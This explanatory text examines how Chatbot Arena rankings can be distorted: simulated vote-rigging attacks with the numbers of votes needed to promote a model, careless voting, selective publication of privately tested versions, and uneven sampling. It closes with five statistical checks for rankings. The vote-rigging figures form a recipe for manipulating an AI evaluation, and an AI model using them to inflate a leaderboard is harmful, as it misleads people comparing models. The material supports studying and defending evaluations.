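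In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a leading model lost to much weaker ones, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena. GPT-5.1 compared the answers and rated the leading model's as clearly better. Leaderboard operators can check such votes for mistakes. But if they delete votes just because they are surprising, they will exaggerate the lead of the strong models, since upsets are a normal part of the data.

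If the ranking changes when the program refits the scores without the removed votes, that proves the ranking is fragile. A ranking that passes the test may still be fragile, because the program can miss votes that matter a great deal together when none stands out alone.

### Rigged and careless votes

An attacker can add votes as well as remove them. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who knows which model wrote each answer. With 20,000 rigged votes, the attacker raised a target model by about four places on average when voting only in that model's contests, and by about ten when voting in all contests. Votes in other contests help because the scores depend on one another. A rival that loses more of those contests drops in score, and the target can pass it. Real attackers have to guess which model wrote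 each answer, so these figures are an upper bound.

An attacker needs fewer votes to promote a model that has been tested little. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), co-written by organisers of Chatbot Arena, simulated attacks to promote a model ranked 129th, which had 2,443 votes. Raising it one place took 126 votes, ten places 645 and fifty places 1,246. An attacker who recognised the model's answers only 90% of the time needed 1,383 votes to raise it fifty places.

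The study proposes defences such as logins, limits on voting and detection of suspicious voters. Chatbot Arena already limits votes per internet address and uses a test to keep out bots. Both sets of results come from simulations, so they show what an attack would require, not that anyone has carried one out. A bootstrap offers no protection, because it counts rigged votes as real and its interval narrows as their number grows.

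Careless voters can do similar damage. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A company can also influence its rank by choosing which score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests among 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that companies could test several versions of a model anonymously and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

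The best score among many versions of a model is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good, because part of its lead is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two scores' uncertainty intervals overlap. A 17-point gap is ordinary when each score is uncertain by about 20 points, so luck alone can move a model several places in that part of the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

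The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. Arena simulated identical versions and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

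These figures measure different things. Arena's figure covers only the gain from luck. It is plausible because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best score among 50 equally good versions is typically a little over two standard errors above their average. If the versions differ in quality, the best one also gains because voters prefer it, which Arena counts as the leaderboard working as intended. It still matters to a reader comparing companies that one company chose from 27 versions and another submitted only one.

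Arena also says that the effect of luck fades as new votes arrive after release. Under an earlier policy, LMArena marked a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if its developer had tested more than ten versions. But if 3,000 old votes give a model an 11-point advantage, combining them with 2,000 fresh votes still leaves about 6.6 points of it. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the advantage at once. In July 2026 Arena restricted the model Claude Fable 5 to votes from 1 July onwards on four of its leaderboards, but gave no reason in the changelog.

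Software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first public reply for not addressing the hidden scores, from which the public could also learn how well each company is doing. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions. It requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears and marks scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

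### Uneven sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy describes sampling as typically uniform, with new and leading models sampled more often.

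Arena also says it reweights the votes so that the scores are unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Reweighting can correct for pairs that appear too often or too rarely, but it can't supply votes on pairs that never appear, such as a model that has left the site and one added later. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, but the site's public code listed only 47 of them as retired.

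Retiring a model can distort a ranking if the mix of prompts later changes. On Chatbot Arena, English prompts fell from more than 80% of the total in April 2023 to just over half by January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two tasks. Model D almost always lost to model B on the first task but usually beat it on the second. Retiring D before the second task became common changed the final order of the models. The simulation does not measure how much retirement has distorted Chatbot Arena's ranking.

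Companies whose models appear more often on Arena also receive more of its users' prompts, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a language model on different amounts of Arena data. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Arena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. If it does, a high rank would partly reflect training on the kind of requests that Arena's visitors make.

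### Five checks, in order

Someone who has collected comparisons can test a ranking in five steps. The order matters, because a failure at an early step can make the later ones meaningless.

| Check | What a failure means | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Do enough comparisons link the items? | The votes do not settle the order between groups | Separate rankings, until more votes link the groups |
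| Do cycles exceed noise? | No single set of scores fits the votes | Results for each pair, or a ranking for each kind of prompt |
| Does the order survive another tie rule? | A convention decides the order | The affected items as equals |
| Does it survive another pool of labellers? | The order holds only for the people who voted | A ranking for each pool |
| Does it survive the loss of a few votes? | The lead may be too small to rely on | The affected items as equals, if the interval for their difference includes zero |

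The Bradley-Terry model has a single, finite best fit only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Even when that condition holds, there can be too few votes between groups for a useful comparison. If two groups of models have thousands of votes within each group but only 30 between them, the gap between the groups is uncertain by about 120 Elo points either way, however precise the scores within each group are.

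For the second check, the developer compares the cyclic share of the votes with the share the fitted model would produce by chance, as Xing did. If the votes fail this check, the order of close items may depend on which pairs have the most votes. Passing the check does not rule out cycles, especially when few triples are complete.

The third check should use defensible rules, such as dropping ties, counting them as half votes and fitting a tie model, but not a fixed order.

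A new pool of labellers will often change the order of close items by chance. The developer should therefore also split the original pool at random into two halves and compare their rankings. If the rankings from experts and crowd workers differ no more than those from two random halves of the same size, there is no evidence that the two groups want different things. Anand and colleagues found that, with five or seven systems, 100 to 200 listeners were enough to recover nearly the same order as the full set of votes, though the scores were still uncertain by about 10 points either way.

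For the reason given above, the developer should judge the last check by the number of votes removed relative to √n. The developer should also read those votes. If they come from one labeller or one kind of prompt, that may be the problem, rather than the size of the lead.

A ranking can pass all five checks and still be wrong if both pools of labellers share a bias. To detect such a bias, the developer needs evidence outside the votes, such as answers that someone has checked for accuracy.

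### When to report groups of equals

A strict order is justified when the interval for the difference between each pair of neighbours excludes zero and the checks do not reverse the order. Otherwise, a leaderboard should present close items as equal. It should also present items as equal when the difference is real but too small to matter, such as a win rate of 50.8%.

A ranking can't always be divided into groups. Suppose A, B and C score 1,060, 1,045 and 1,030, and a gap must exceed 20 points to be clear. A and B are then equal, and so are B and C, but A is clearly better than C. The same pattern occurs when a labeller can't notice small differences. Any division into separate groups misrepresents this pattern. For example, putting A and B in one group and C in another implies that B is better than C, which the votes do not show.

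Ranking each item by how many others clearly beat it puts A and B first and C second. This gives the best place each item could hold but not the worst. A range shows both: A is first or second, B is anywhere from first to third, and C is second or third. Ameli and colleagues instead group chatbots into tiers by how similarly they perform, which is easier to read but requires choosing where to divide the tiers.

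A developer who has to pick one model from a tied group can still choose the one ranked first. If two models' win rates differ by a percentage point or less, picking the worse one makes little difference, and price or speed is a better reason to prefer one of them.
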